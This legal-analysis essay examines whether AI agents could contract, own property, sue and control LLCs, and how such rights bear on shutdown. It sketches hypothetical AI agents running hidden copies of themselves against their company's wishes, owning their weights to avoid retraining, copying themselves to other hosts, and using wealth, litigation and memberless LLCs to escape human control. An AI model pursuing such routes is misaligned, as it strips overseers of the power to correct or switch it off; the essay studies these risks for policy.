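An AI agent that does only what its company wants gains almost nothing from contracting in its own name. It can already use the company's accounts and credit rating, and the company can probably borrow at a lower rate than the agent could.

The capacity to contract matters more to an AI agent with no principal, such as the one in Leibo and colleagues' example that keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it orders six months of server time on credit, E-SIGN protects the contract only if the order is attributable to some person. Under the Model Law, a court would look for whoever deployed the system or benefits from it, and might settle on the heirs, who may never have heard of the software. If the court found nobody, the host could not sue anyone for the unpaid months, and no one could sue the host for failing to deliver. This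 uncertainty gives sellers good reason to insist on payment in advance. The power to contract would give such an agent its first access to credit and long-term commitments, if it had some means of paying.

The capacity to make contracts also matters when an AI agent has aims that its principal does not share. Suppose a company's AI agent is trying to get more copies of itself running, against the company's wishes. Today it could rent servers on the company's account. The company might have to pay for them, but it would receive the bill and could cancel the rental or use the servers for something else. If the AI agent had rented the servers in its own name, the company would receive no bill and could not cancel the rental. Because the company owns the software, it could still demand that the host delete the copies, but it would first have to learn that they existed.

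Present law also gives companies a reason to supervise their AI agents, because they must pay for orders the agents place even if they did not want them. A $1,000 spending limit therefore protects the company as well as everyone else. If the contract bound only the AI agent, the company would not have to pay and would have less reason to supervise it. Chesterman similarly objects that AI personhood could let developers build autonomous systems, disclaim control over them and leave the systems to take the blame. One option he lists would let AI systems act for humans in areas such as trading and logistics, but never in their own name. The law could instead let an AI agent make contracts but require its developer to guarantee its debts. The developer would then have to keep supervising the agent, but the guarantee would not help if the developer had disappeared.

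### Contracts without property

A legislature could let AI agents make contracts without letting them own anything. Suppose an AI agent under this law does a firm's bookkeeping for $3,000 a month. The firm owes the payment under a valid contract, but the money belongs to the AI agent's owner as soon as it arrives. After a year the AI agent has earned $36,000 but has no money to pay Maya for the cooling repair, so she might collect nothing even if she won in court.

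Human debtors with no savings can pay out of future wages, and courts can order employers to hand over part of those wages, but this AI agent's future earnings already belong to someone else. The agent may also be easy to copy, and a copy running under a new name could look to lenders like a borrower with a clean record. Anyone who understood these risks would ask for payment in advance, which the agent could not make, or for a guarantee from a company, which would make the agent dependent on a principal again.

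An AI agent that could make contracts but not own money could still trade one service for another. For example, it could keep itself running by doing a hosting company's bookkeeping in return for server time. It would struggle to grow this way, because unused hours may expire and a bankrupt host would supply nothing.

Contract and property also overlap. Lawyers generally treat a debt as the creditor's property, which the creditor can usually sell. An AI agent with $1 million in prepaid, resellable server credits, valid for ten years, would be rich even if it legally owned nothing. To keep AI agents from building up wealth, a legislature would have to limit the contractual claims they can hold as well as the land, money and machines they can own.

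## Owning property

If an AI agent can make contracts but can't own property, each payment it receives immediately belongs to its owner. If it could own property, it could keep the money, buy things and exclude others, including its developer, from using them. But "ownership", like "right", is a loose term, and an AI agent could have some parts of ownership without the rest.

The standard list of those parts comes from "Ownership", a 1961 essay by the legal scholar A. M. Honoré, which lists eleven "incidents" of full ownership. Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, describes Honoré as internationally known for his work on ownership and Roman law. Suppose an AI agent owns a rack of computers worth $100,000 and rents it to customers for $40,000 a year. Most incidents mix several of Hohfeld's positions, so the table gives the main ones.

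| Honoré's incident | Main position | What it means for the AI agent's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Claim | Other people must not take them or break into the room |
| Right to use | Privilege | The AI agent may run its own programs on them |
| Right to manage | Power | It can decide who else uses them, and on what terms |
| Right to the income | Claim | The $40,000 in rent belongs to it |
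| Right to the capital | Power and privilege | It can sell, give away or pledge them, and may scrap them |
| Right to security | Immunity | Others cannot strip it of title against its will |
| Transmissibility | Power | It can pass them on to a successor |
| Absence of term | Immunity | Its title does not run out on a set date |
| Duty to prevent harm | Duty | It must not use them to injure others |
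| Exposure to execution (Honoré's "liability") | Exposure | Creditors who win in court can have them sold |
| Residuary character | Privilege and claim | When a customer's rental ends, the use of them returns to it |

A legislature could grant these incidents separately. Leibo and colleagues borrow this idea from the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, in which someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Becker writes in *Property Rights* that only the right to the capital could be a kind of ownership by itself. But an AI agent could not accumulate much with that right alone if its developer could cancel its title at will.

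### Which incidents let wealth grow

Using property does not by itself make an AI agent richer. If a company lets its AI agent run programs on $1 million worth of computers, the agent has a valuable privilege but still owns nothing at the end of the year. A right to the income from the computers would give the agent their rent, and immunity from expropriation would stop the company from taking that rent back. The agent could then use the rent to buy more computers, so its gains could compound. This immunity is never complete, because governments tax property and can take it for public use, and the constitutional limits on such seizures might not protect an AI agent.

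The power to pledge lets an owner borrow against something without giving it up. Suppose lenders will advance 60% of the value of computers. An AI agent pledges its $100,000 rack of computers for $60,000, spends the loan on more computers, pledges those for $36,000, and so on. Its holdings approach $100,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $250,000, of which $150,000 is debt. Computers lose value quickly, so a careful lender would advance less. At 30%, the limit would be about $143,000. Lenders will make such loans only if they can legally seize and sell the computers when the borrower fails to pay.

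An AI agent's ability to own property indefinitely would matter because human fortunes are divided at death. If a woman leaves $9 million equally to three children, and each of them does the same, her nine grandchildren get $1 million each, ignoring taxes, spending and investment returns. An AI agent that never died would still have $9 million. Companies and foundations already outlast people, but the people who run them retire, quarrel and change their minds.

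AI systems do not currently last long, though. Anthropic switched its office shopkeeper to newer models between the first and second phases of Project Vend. If the shopkeeper had owned its profits, someone would have had to decide whether the new model was the same owner. If it was not, the old model would have needed to leave its property to the new one. Copying raises a similar problem, because two copies of an agent could each claim the same bank account.

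### Management without title in Rome

The Roman *peculium*, a fund that an enslaved person managed and a master owned, shows that someone can do business without owning the assets they manage. Buckland's chapter *The Slave as Man* (online 2010) explains that slaves in commerce had such a fund almost as a matter of course, which made it "more or less safe to deal with" them. People commonly spoke of the fund as the slave's own.

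*Callistus's Case* (Zwalve) describes a creditor, Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave. The slave's owner refused to pay more than the fund contained, so in about 222 CE Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue for the rest. Roman law also allowed claims on other grounds, such as that the master had ordered the transaction or profited from it. In one case, a slave who rented a farm from his master bought oxen for it and went bankrupt without paying. The seller could try to recover the price from the fund, or from the master on the ground that he now had the oxen.

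Masters also benefited from slave-run businesses, which gave them an indirect form of limited liability that ordinary partnerships did not, according to Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci's *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*. Historians disagree about how large these businesses became. Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013) reports Fleckner's objection that no surviving source shows anyone using the *peculium* to organise larger ventures, and that its rules suited such ventures poorly. The *peculium* is therefore good evidence that a manager without title can trade on credit, but weak evidence that such a manager can build a large business.

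The master could withdraw the fund. If he did so to cheat creditors, a court could count the missing money as if it were still there, but the slave had no such remedy. Masters sometimes let slaves buy their freedom with the fund, which gave the slaves a reason to make it grow. But the slave had to rely on the master's word, because the money legally belonged to the master already.

A company that gives its AI agent $1 million to invest is in the master's position. If the agent turned the money into $3 million, the company could take all of it at any time, so the agent would have to keep the company satisfied, or at least appear to. The agent would not face that pressure if it legally owned the money.

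### Money, computers and model weights

Money would be the most useful thing for an AI agent to own, because it can buy almost everything else. Ownership would mainly change who else could spend the money. A developer can now empty its AI agent's account, but if the agent owned the money, the developer would need the agent's consent or a court order to take it.

Owning computers would free an AI agent from hosts that can suspend its service. A developer that cuts the power today is usually switching off its own computers or ending its own rental. If the agent owned the computers, the developer would be interfering with someone else's property. The agent would still need a building, electricity, cooling, repairs and replacements for aging chips, and a landlord or power company could stop it much as a host could. Renting would usually be more convenient, so owning hardware would matter most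 to an agent that expected hosts to turn it away.

An AI agent might also want to own its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Whoever controls the weights can copy, retrain or delete the system. If the AI agent had title to them, its developer would lose the privilege of retraining it and would have a duty to leave it alone. An AI agent trying to preserve its present goals might value that protection more than money.

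Owning model weights would suit most AI agents badly, because many of them share a model. If Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, owned all rights in the Claude model it runs on, it could forbid every other business to use that model. Giving Luna title to a single copy would avoid this, but the developer could still retrain or delete the other copies, and Luna would need computers to run its own. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An AI agent built on such a model could get a copy without owning it, and would need title only to stop others from interfering with that copy.

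Ownership would also create a risk for the AI agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could "arrest" an AI agent's core software after a judgment against it. If the agent owned its weights, creditors might be able to force a sale, and the buyer would then own the system that had run up the debts. Creditors can seize a human debtor's delivery van but not the debtor's body, so a legislature that let AI agents own their weights would have to decide whether to treat those weights more like the van or the body.

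### Creative works and inventions

People can also acquire property by creating it, but American law does not let AI systems do so. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested this in both copyright and patent law. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

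One of the court's reasons was that a copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the Act. The judges also cited rules that measure a copyright's length by the author's life and pass certain rights to the author's widow or children. They did not say that AI systems would become authors if the law let them own property, and they pointed out that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law forbade them to own copyrights. The judges relied on no single provision and concluded that the Act as a whole requires an author to be human. An AI agent with full property rights would therefore still need Congress to change the Copyright Act before it could be an author.

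Thaler did not get the copyright either. He argued that he should own it as the machine's employer, because the Act counts an employer as the author when it hires someone to make a work. The court answered that this rule only transfers rights in work that a human first created. It did not decide whether Thaler could claim to be the author because he built and used the machine, since he had not properly raised that argument with the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). The justices could still take up the human-author rule in another case, according to *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

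The result for patents was similar. Thaler named another AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of two inventions and filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor, which rules out corporations as well as software. Without a valid inventor, Thaler had no patent rights to acquire.

People who use AI as a tool can still get patents. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment. A person who uses an AI system's ideas can be the inventor if she forms a definite idea of the complete invention, but a general goal or research plan is not enough. The office also instructs examiners to reject applications that name an AI system as an inventor. South Africa has granted patents naming the AI system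 DABUS as the inventor, but an applicant cannot use a foreign filing that names only an AI system as the inventor to claim an earlier filing date in the United States.

These rules make companies' patents less secure as AI systems do more of the inventing. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the guidance does not bind courts. A court might invalidate all of a patent's claims, the numbered statements of what it covers, if even one lacked a human inventor. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that valuations of AI-assisted inventions should count doubt about who invented them as a separate risk.

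The human-inventor rule would limit an AI agent's wealth less than it may seem to. Corporations cannot be inventors, but they own many patents that inventors have transferred to them. An AI agent that could own property could buy patents and copyrights in the same way. It could not patent an invention it made alone, so it would do better to keep that invention secret. 商傳媒 suggests companies consider doing this when they cannot identify a human inventor. Secrecy also works to some extent without legal rights, since a secret manufacturing method can earn money until someone else learns it. But an AI agent without legal capacity could not sue anyone who stole the secret.

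### Is ownership the decisive capacity?

On one view, ownership is the decisive capacity because no other capacity lets an AI agent keep what it gains. Roman slaves, for example, could trade and obtain credit but had no title to what they built up. An owner, by contrast, can become rich without making contracts, as a child can when an adult manages the child's fortune. Ownership also supports other capacities, since lenders want collateral and plaintiffs want a defendant who can pay.

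But the child depends on an adult. If the AI agent with the $100,000 rack of computers had no other legal capacity, it could not buy electricity or hire a technician, so the computers would sit idle and lose value. It also could not rent them out, so its right to the income from them would be worthless. If a neighbour took the computers, the police might prosecute him for theft, but the AI agent could not sue to get them back. Several of Honoré's incidents of ownership, such as the powers to manage, sell and pledge, require an owner who can deal with other people.

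An AI agent therefore seems to need legal title to build a fortune that its principal cannot take, but title alone is far from sufficient. Lawmakers who want to bar AI systems from holding property would deny them title, though an AI agent could still manage a company's money.

A human guardian could supply the capacities that an AI owner lacked. New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is an organisation connected with a group of humans, and that the river itself remains an object. If a guardian controlled an AI agent's property, the agent would have title without management, the reverse of the Roman arrangement. The property would then be of little use to the agent for seeking power, unless the guardian followed the agent's advice. A guardian paid according to investment returns would have a strong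 reason to follow good advice.

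## Going to court and holding constitutional protections

A guardian could sue on behalf of an AI agent that owned property, but the guardian might settle for too little or not sue at all. An AI agent that could go to court itself could defend its property without anyone's help.

In Hohfeld's terms, suing is a power. A plaintiff who files a lawsuit forces the defendant to answer or lose by default. If she wins and he still doesn't pay, officials can take the money from his bank account or sell his car. She may not do either herself, so a lawsuit is a way of getting the state to use force for her.

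### What a plaintiff needs

To win a lawsuit in its own name, an AI agent would need capacity, standing and a claim. A legislature could grant one of these and withhold the others.

| Requirement | What the court asks | A person who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to sue | Can this plaintiff conduct a lawsuit in its own name? | A six-year-old with a broken leg, who must sue through an adult |
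| Standing | Did the defendant cause the plaintiff an injury that a court can remedy? | A man who is angry that a shop cheated a stranger |
| Claim in contract or tort | Did the defendant breach a duty to the plaintiff? | A baker who loses customers to a cheaper rival |

Kolt notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and standing, and suggests they might work around this by asking humans for help. Websites such as Rent-A-Human already let AI agents hire people. But a hired human could not collect a debt for an AI agent that has no legal claim to it. The human would have to make the contract in her own name, and could then keep the money.

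American courts have considered whether animals can use habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging detention that one person can start on another's behalf. Quartz describes the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo whose lawyers wanted to move her to a sanctuary. New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two in 2022, but the dissenters would have opened the procedure to any "autonomous being". In an earlier case, a lower New York court reasoned that chimpanzees could not bear legal duties. That reason would be weaker against an AI agent that owned money and could pay its debts, although Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, doubts that anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. Even if an AI agent could use habeas corpus, the procedure would not help it collect an unpaid bill.

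An AI agent's protection also depends on which claims it can bring. A tort claim, a civil claim for a wrong such as theft, fraud or careless damage, can be brought against strangers as well as business partners. An agent with only contract claims could sue a host that failed to deliver server time, but not a hacker who emptied its wallet.

Some tort claims would also restrict people who wanted to stop an AI agent. Someone who persuades a company to break a contract may have to pay the other party's losses. If a worried developer asked five hosts to cut off an AI agent's servers, the agent might sue the developer for this. The developer might win by arguing that it was protecting the public, but it would still have to pay its lawyers. A legislature could prevent such suits by letting AI agents sue for theft but not for interference with their contracts.

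### Debts, threats and cheap lawsuits

Suppose 1,000 customers each owe an AI agent $300, and a third of them would not pay unless they feared a lawsuit. The power to sue is then worth about $100,000 to the agent, even if it rarely files a case. The same fear would discourage people from stealing its computers.

American courts also let each side in a lawsuit demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, so an AI agent suing its developer could ask for emails about plans to retrain it. A judge could limit the request, and the developer could demand the agent's logs in return.

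A company can already go to court and claim constitutional protections when its AI agent does business in the company's name, and the agent can draft the court papers. Giving the agent its own power to sue would also allow lawsuits that the company does not want, including lawsuits against the company.

Cheap legal work could let AI agents use this power to extract settlements as well as to defend themselves. A lawsuit is worth *pJ* − *c* to the plaintiff, where *p* is the chance of winning, *J* the award and *c* the plaintiff's legal costs. Each side in an American case usually pays its own lawyers, so the defendant expects to lose *pJ* + *d*, where *d* is the cost of the defence. The defendant will therefore often pay more than the claim is worth to settle it. The table shows a claim for $10,000 with a 10% chance of success.

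| Who is litigating | Plaintiff's costs | Defendant's costs | Value of suing | Most the defendant would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on both sides | $5,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 | Little, because the threat is not credible |
| AI agent against a human with a lawyer | $200 | $5,000 | $800 | $6,000 |
| AI systems doing the work on both sides | $200 | $200 | $800 | $1,200 |

An AI agent that settled 5,000 such claims for $2,000 each would collect $10 million, though it would expect to win only $5 million if every case went to trial. It could also sue at a loss to deter hosts and journalists from acting against it.

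Courts can discourage this by dismissing weak claims early, fining lawyers who file frivolous ones, and making habitual litigants ask permission before suing again. A filing fee of $900 would turn each of the AI agent's lawsuits into a $100 loss. But a high fee would also deter people with good claims for small sums, unless it applied only to AI plaintiffs. The advantage also shrinks if defendants have cheap AI help of their own, as the last row shows. People and companies can already use AI systems to draft lawsuits in bulk, so courts may need these deterrents whether or not AI agents can sue.

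### Why being open to lawsuits helps

A host will give credit more readily to an AI agent it can sue, but it needs a defendant it can identify, an address for the court papers and assets it can reach. Ehrett asks whether the responsible entity would be the chatbot or the underlying model, which may run in many data centres at once. An AI agent that registered under one name and left a $1 million deposit with an insurer might therefore get better credit terms than one with $5 million in a secret wallet.

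A legislature could let people sue AI agents without letting AI agents sue anyone. This would protect an agent's creditors, but its customers could refuse to pay their bills, so the agent would have to ask for payment in advance. If an AI agent could sue but not be sued, few people would want to deal with it.

Kolt doubts that legal penalties would deter AI agents. Developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, humans may be unable to disable very capable systems, and an AI agent's motives may differ from those of a person or company. A host with an unpaid bill can take $500 from a deposit even if the loss doesn't deter the agent. Deterrence matters much more for a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, because no deposit would cover the victims' losses.

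### Due process and compensation

Tort and contract claims protect an owner mainly from private people. Governments can also take property, but the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid them to deprive any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". In Hohfeld's terms, this is a partial immunity, because the government lacks the power to take property unless it follows a fair procedure.

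*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes how American courts decide how much procedure due process requires. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. Suppose officials suspect that an AI agent with $1 million has committed fraud. If they had to warn it before freezing its account, it could move the money within seconds. In urgent cases, courts let governments seize property before holding a hearing, so due process would not necessarily prevent a quick freeze. But the officials would have to justify the freeze later and release the money if they could not.

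The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If the government took an AI agent's $10 million data centre, it would owe the agent $10 million, which the agent could spend on another data centre. The immunity would therefore protect the agent's wealth more than its particular property. Taxes, fines and the confiscation of criminal profits generally do not require compensation.

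Constitutional protections could make property rights for AI agents expensive to reverse. If a legislature let AI agents own property and they held $50 billion ten years later, confiscating it all might require paying $50 billion in compensation. The legislature could reduce this risk by attaching conditions from the start, such as titles that expire after a fixed period.

It is unclear whether AI agents would have these protections. The amendments protect a "person", and judges would have to decide whether an AI agent was a person in the constitutional sense, even if a statute let it own a bank account.

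### What companies already have

Companies count as persons for many constitutional purposes. The usual starting point is the 1886 Supreme Court case *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*. According to Quartz, the Court's opinion did not decide the constitutional question. The court reporter, a former railroad executive, added a remark by the chief justice that the Fourteenth Amendment protects corporations, and later courts relied on it.

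| Legal position | Do US companies have it? | What an AI-run company could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to sue, and exposure to lawsuits | Yes | Collect debts, and borrow from lenders who can take it to court |
| Due process | Yes | Demand a hearing if the government freezes its account |
| Compensation for takings | Yes | Replace a data centre that the government takes |
| Protection from unreasonable searches | Yes, but weaker than a person's at home | Insist on a warrant for some inspections |
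| Free speech, including independent political spending | Yes | Pay for advertisements against AI regulation |
| Privilege of refusing to give self-incriminating evidence | No | Nothing, so it must hand over its records |
| Power to vote | No | Nothing |

An AI-run company would have these legal positions because it is a company. The AI agent running it would not hold them itself, but it could decide when to use them for as long as the owners left it in charge.

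### Turning wealth into political power

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not stop corporations from spending money on political messages they produce independently of a candidate. Corporations still may not give money directly to candidates for federal office.

The ruling lets a company turn profits into political influence. An AI-run company that earned $10 million a year could spend $1 million on advertisements against a bill to restrict such companies. If the bill failed, the company could keep earning and would have more to spend on the next campaign. Advertisements often change few votes, though, and supporters of the bill could buy their own.

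According to Quartz, the Court treated corporations as "associations of citizens" whose members keep their right to speak. That reasoning suits a company with thousands of shareholders, but it fits poorly when an AI runs the company and its only member signed a form and then took no part in the business. It would not cover a company with no human members.

But the Court also reasoned that political speech is valuable to the public whoever is speaking. Character.AI, a chatbot company, made a similar argument after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued it in 2024. Its lawyers wrote that the First Amendment protects "speech, not just human speakers". Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Ehrett points out that she did not rule that it wasn't, and thinks the case law tends towards protecting such output as the speech of the company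 behind it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because, in Quartz's summary, nobody expresses themselves when a generative AI system produces text, images or sound. This matters for safety because many rules for AI systems limit what they may say, such as how to make a nerve agent. If the outputs were protected, courts might apply their strictest test to such rules. Quartz reports that a growing body of scholarship sees serious First Amendment problems with these rules. A developer could argue that it expresses itself by training and instructing its model, much as a newspaper does by choosing its articles. Users could add that they have an interest in hearing the answers. Salib's argument is stronger when an AI system writes something that its developer neither foresaw nor endorsed.

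The argument would do less to limit political spending. If a human owner reads an advertisement written by an AI system, agrees with it and pays to broadcast it, she is expressing herself. An AI-run company could therefore strengthen its case for protection by having a human approve its advertisements.

Companies may also use their speech rights to control what their AI systems do. In May 2026, Quartz described a lawsuit in which Anthropic argued that the Pentagon would be compelling it to speak by forcing it to build tools it considered unethical. That right belongs to Anthropic, not to its Claude models. An AI-run company could try the same argument against a law requiring it to build monitoring or a shutdown mechanism into its software, though a court might treat the law as an ordinary product safety rule.

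Ehrett expects AI personhood to benefit developers most. They control the computing power, so they could withdraw their models from public use and flood online debate with their own views. If courts recognised the models themselves as persons, developers could claim to speak for them, as guardians do. This is plausible as long as AI systems depend on their developers. But an AI agent with its own money could hire its own lobbyists, and might want different laws from those its developer wants.

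### Would AI rights rule out an off-switch?

The 2026 blog post *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that rights for AI systems "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", even if they are dangerous. Alexander and Simon attribute the same worry to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark.

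Alexander and Simon reply that the law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons, with fundamental rights like those of humans, and still require an off-switch. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would. Their suggested criteria include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises, so a system that nobody could align would probably not qualify.

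Their argument depends on the difference between suspending and deleting a system. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continue existing, like a human's right to life. Deletion would destroy the system, whereas suspension would stop it running but preserve its weights and current state, so it could later resume where it left off. Humans have no close equivalent, since a prisoner keeps aging. Suspension would therefore restrict only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty to protect the public, through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment.

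When rights conflict, courts in many countries ask whether a less harmful measure would achieve the same aim. Alexander and Simon conclude that this test would permit suspending an AI in almost every case that matters for safety. Deleting an AI would be harder to justify, because suspension usually removes the danger. They would allow deletion, if at all, only after a trial with safeguards like those for the death penalty.

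Alexander and Simon also sketch a procedure in which a trusted AI system without rights of its own would watch for warning signs and immediately suspend a dangerous AI person. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative chosen in advance would speak for the suspended system. The board's decision would be temporary and open to appeal. At each later review, the government might have to show why the suspension should continue, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion. They add that a system confident that it would be switched on again would have less reason to resist suspension.

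### An AI agent with lawyers and $100 million

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who defends AI rights, is less optimistic. His essay *Debatable AI Persons* warns that giving even partial rights to systems that may or may not be persons would make it harder to shut down, test, confine or forcibly modify them. Large numbers of such systems could also sway elections and accumulate great wealth. Alexander and Simon say little about that wealth, so a useful test of their procedure would be an AI person with $100 million and good lawyers.

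If the government orders a company to shut down a valuable AI system today, the company can demand due process for its property. The system's own rights would therefore matter most when the company wanted to switch it off and the system objected. At present the company needs nobody's permission to do that. If AI systems had rights, a company that acted on a suspicion might face a tort claim for the system's lost earnings, which would give the company a reason to wait for an official finding. A legislature could avoid this by protecting developers who suspend a system in good faith.

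Alexander and Simon would suspend the AI person first and review the decision afterwards, which leaves the lawyers little chance to delay the switch. If the law required a hearing first, the AI person could use the time to copy itself to other hosts, and the switch would then have to reach every copy.

Money would make the most difference after the suspension. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before they commit someone to hospital as dangerous. Under a similar standard, the government would have to use research methods that Alexander and Simon themselves describe as in their infancy to prove that a system was dangerous. It would also have to win every review, because a single loss would release the system. If each yearly review had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken release in 20 years would be 1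 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 1% a year, it would be about 18%. An AI person with money could hire good lawyers and expert witnesses, who could raise the yearly figure.

A representative could still invest and spend an AI person's money while its software was suspended. At a 5% return, $100 million would produce $5 million a year for lawyers, experts and political advertisements without reducing the original sum. The government could try to freeze the money too, but it would then have to justify taking the AI person's property as well as its liberty. The representative might also have mixed motives, since someone paid to manage $100 million could lose the job when the software was turned back on.

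Alexander and Simon think none of this is a problem for companies, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. But dissolution is an unreliable way to stop an AI-run company. A state usually needs a reason, such as fraud or missed filings, and the company can contest the dissolution in court. Once the company has paid its creditors, the remaining money goes to its owners, who could form another company and put the same AI agent in charge. The agent's software would keep running throughout unless somebody also turned it off.

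Alexander and Simon are probably right that rights need not forbid an off-switch. They also make the stronger claim that a shutdown would be at least as safe and feasible with rights as without them. This is harder to accept for a rich AI person, because it could pay to fight every decision. A legislature could protect AI systems from deletion without letting them own anything. A suspended system would then have a representative appointed by the review board, but no money of its own to spend on seeking release.

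## Forming and controlling companies

An AI agent that controlled a company might not need legal capacities of its own, because a company can already make contracts, own property and sue. Suppose Rosa is the sole owner (member) of a limited liability company (LLC), puts $100,000 into it, and lets an AI agent make all the company's business decisions.

| Legal position | Who holds it | Who decides how to use it |
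|---|---|---|
| Power to make contracts | The LLC | The AI agent |
| Title to the $100,000 and whatever it buys | The LLC | The AI agent |
| Power to sue | The LLC | The AI agent |
| Power to change the LLC's rules or dismiss the AI agent | Rosa | Rosa |
| Power to take money out or close the LLC | Rosa | Rosa |

Until Rosa uses her powers over the LLC, the AI agent can use the LLC's contracts, money and lawsuits much as a human owner could. Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop for Andon Labs, is in roughly this position. So was a Roman slave with a *peculium*, property that the slave managed but the master legally owned. The AI agent could use the LLC to build wealth that no human could take away, but only if Rosa lost her powers or never used them.

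### An LLC with no human owner

Rosa might be able to give up those powers for good. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first suggested this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern guesses that all of a hundred lawyers would deny that software can buy a house or file a lawsuit. He argues that LLCs are flexible enough to prove them wrong in practice. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), his reply to critics, gives the method in four steps:

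1. Rosa forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs how an LLC works. Under this agreement, the LLC does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers to the LLC the computers that the system runs on and any intellectual property it depends on.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The operating agreement can let software make decisions because contracts often depend on things that neither side controls. For example, an oil company can agree to sell at whatever price a market index shows on Friday. Bayern argues more generally in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can observe. Under such an agreement, an LLC legally places an order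 for ten computers when its software outputs one.

Rosa transfers the software to the LLC because, as its owner, she could delete it. Afterwards the LLC owns the software that runs it, and if Rosa deleted the software she would be destroying the LLC's property. But she can transfer only what she has, so an AI agent that runs on Claude or Gemini would still depend on Anthropic or Google, which could close the account. The method would work better for an agent built on a model whose weights anyone can download.

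Whether the LLC survives Rosa's withdrawal depends on state law. Several states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern points out that this rule is not on the Act's list of dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change. On that reading, Rosa's agreement could replace 90 days with 900 years. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves. Even after dissolution, an LLC can still sue and sell property while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

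### Objections and ways around them

Matthew Scherer criticized this reading in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. By Bayern's account, Scherer argues mainly that an LLC that loses its last member is no longer an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer adds that courts would reject the result of Bayern's reading as absurd even if the statute's words allowed it. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC go without members in some situations. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) also calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes questionable.

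Bayern's answer is good evidence that an LLC can lack members for a while, but weaker evidence that it can lack them permanently. Legislators may have allowed the gap so that a company could wait for a new owner, without meaning to allow companies that nobody would ever own.

A legal challenge might also come too late to be much use. Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. A court would struggle to decide who should get the house, since the seller has already been paid, and the neighbours would struggle to show that anyone had wronged them. An unpaid creditor or a tax office would have a much better reason to ask who controlled the company.

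Rosa could avoid the argument about memberless companies by forming two LLCs. She would give both the same operating agreement, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each LLC would still have one member, so the rule about LLCs without members would not apply. LoPucki regards such companies as a threat to humanity but agrees that this method would probably work, which makes it the best supported of Bayern's methods. Neither scholar relies on a court ruling about a company that software ran alone.

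Bayern also describes LLCs whose human members have no power to overrule the software. An organiser could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to agree before anyone could overrule it. If 20 of them had promised always to vote no, at most 980 could vote yes. Four friends who supported the project could get a similar result by requiring a unanimous vote and promising one another not to interfere. The organiser could also file a false name.

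Bayern thought corporations would be harder to use because they needed a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document replaced the board with an LLC, and Delaware accepted the filing. A filing office checks much less than a court would, but Delaware's statute does allow a corporation's founding document to change who manages it.

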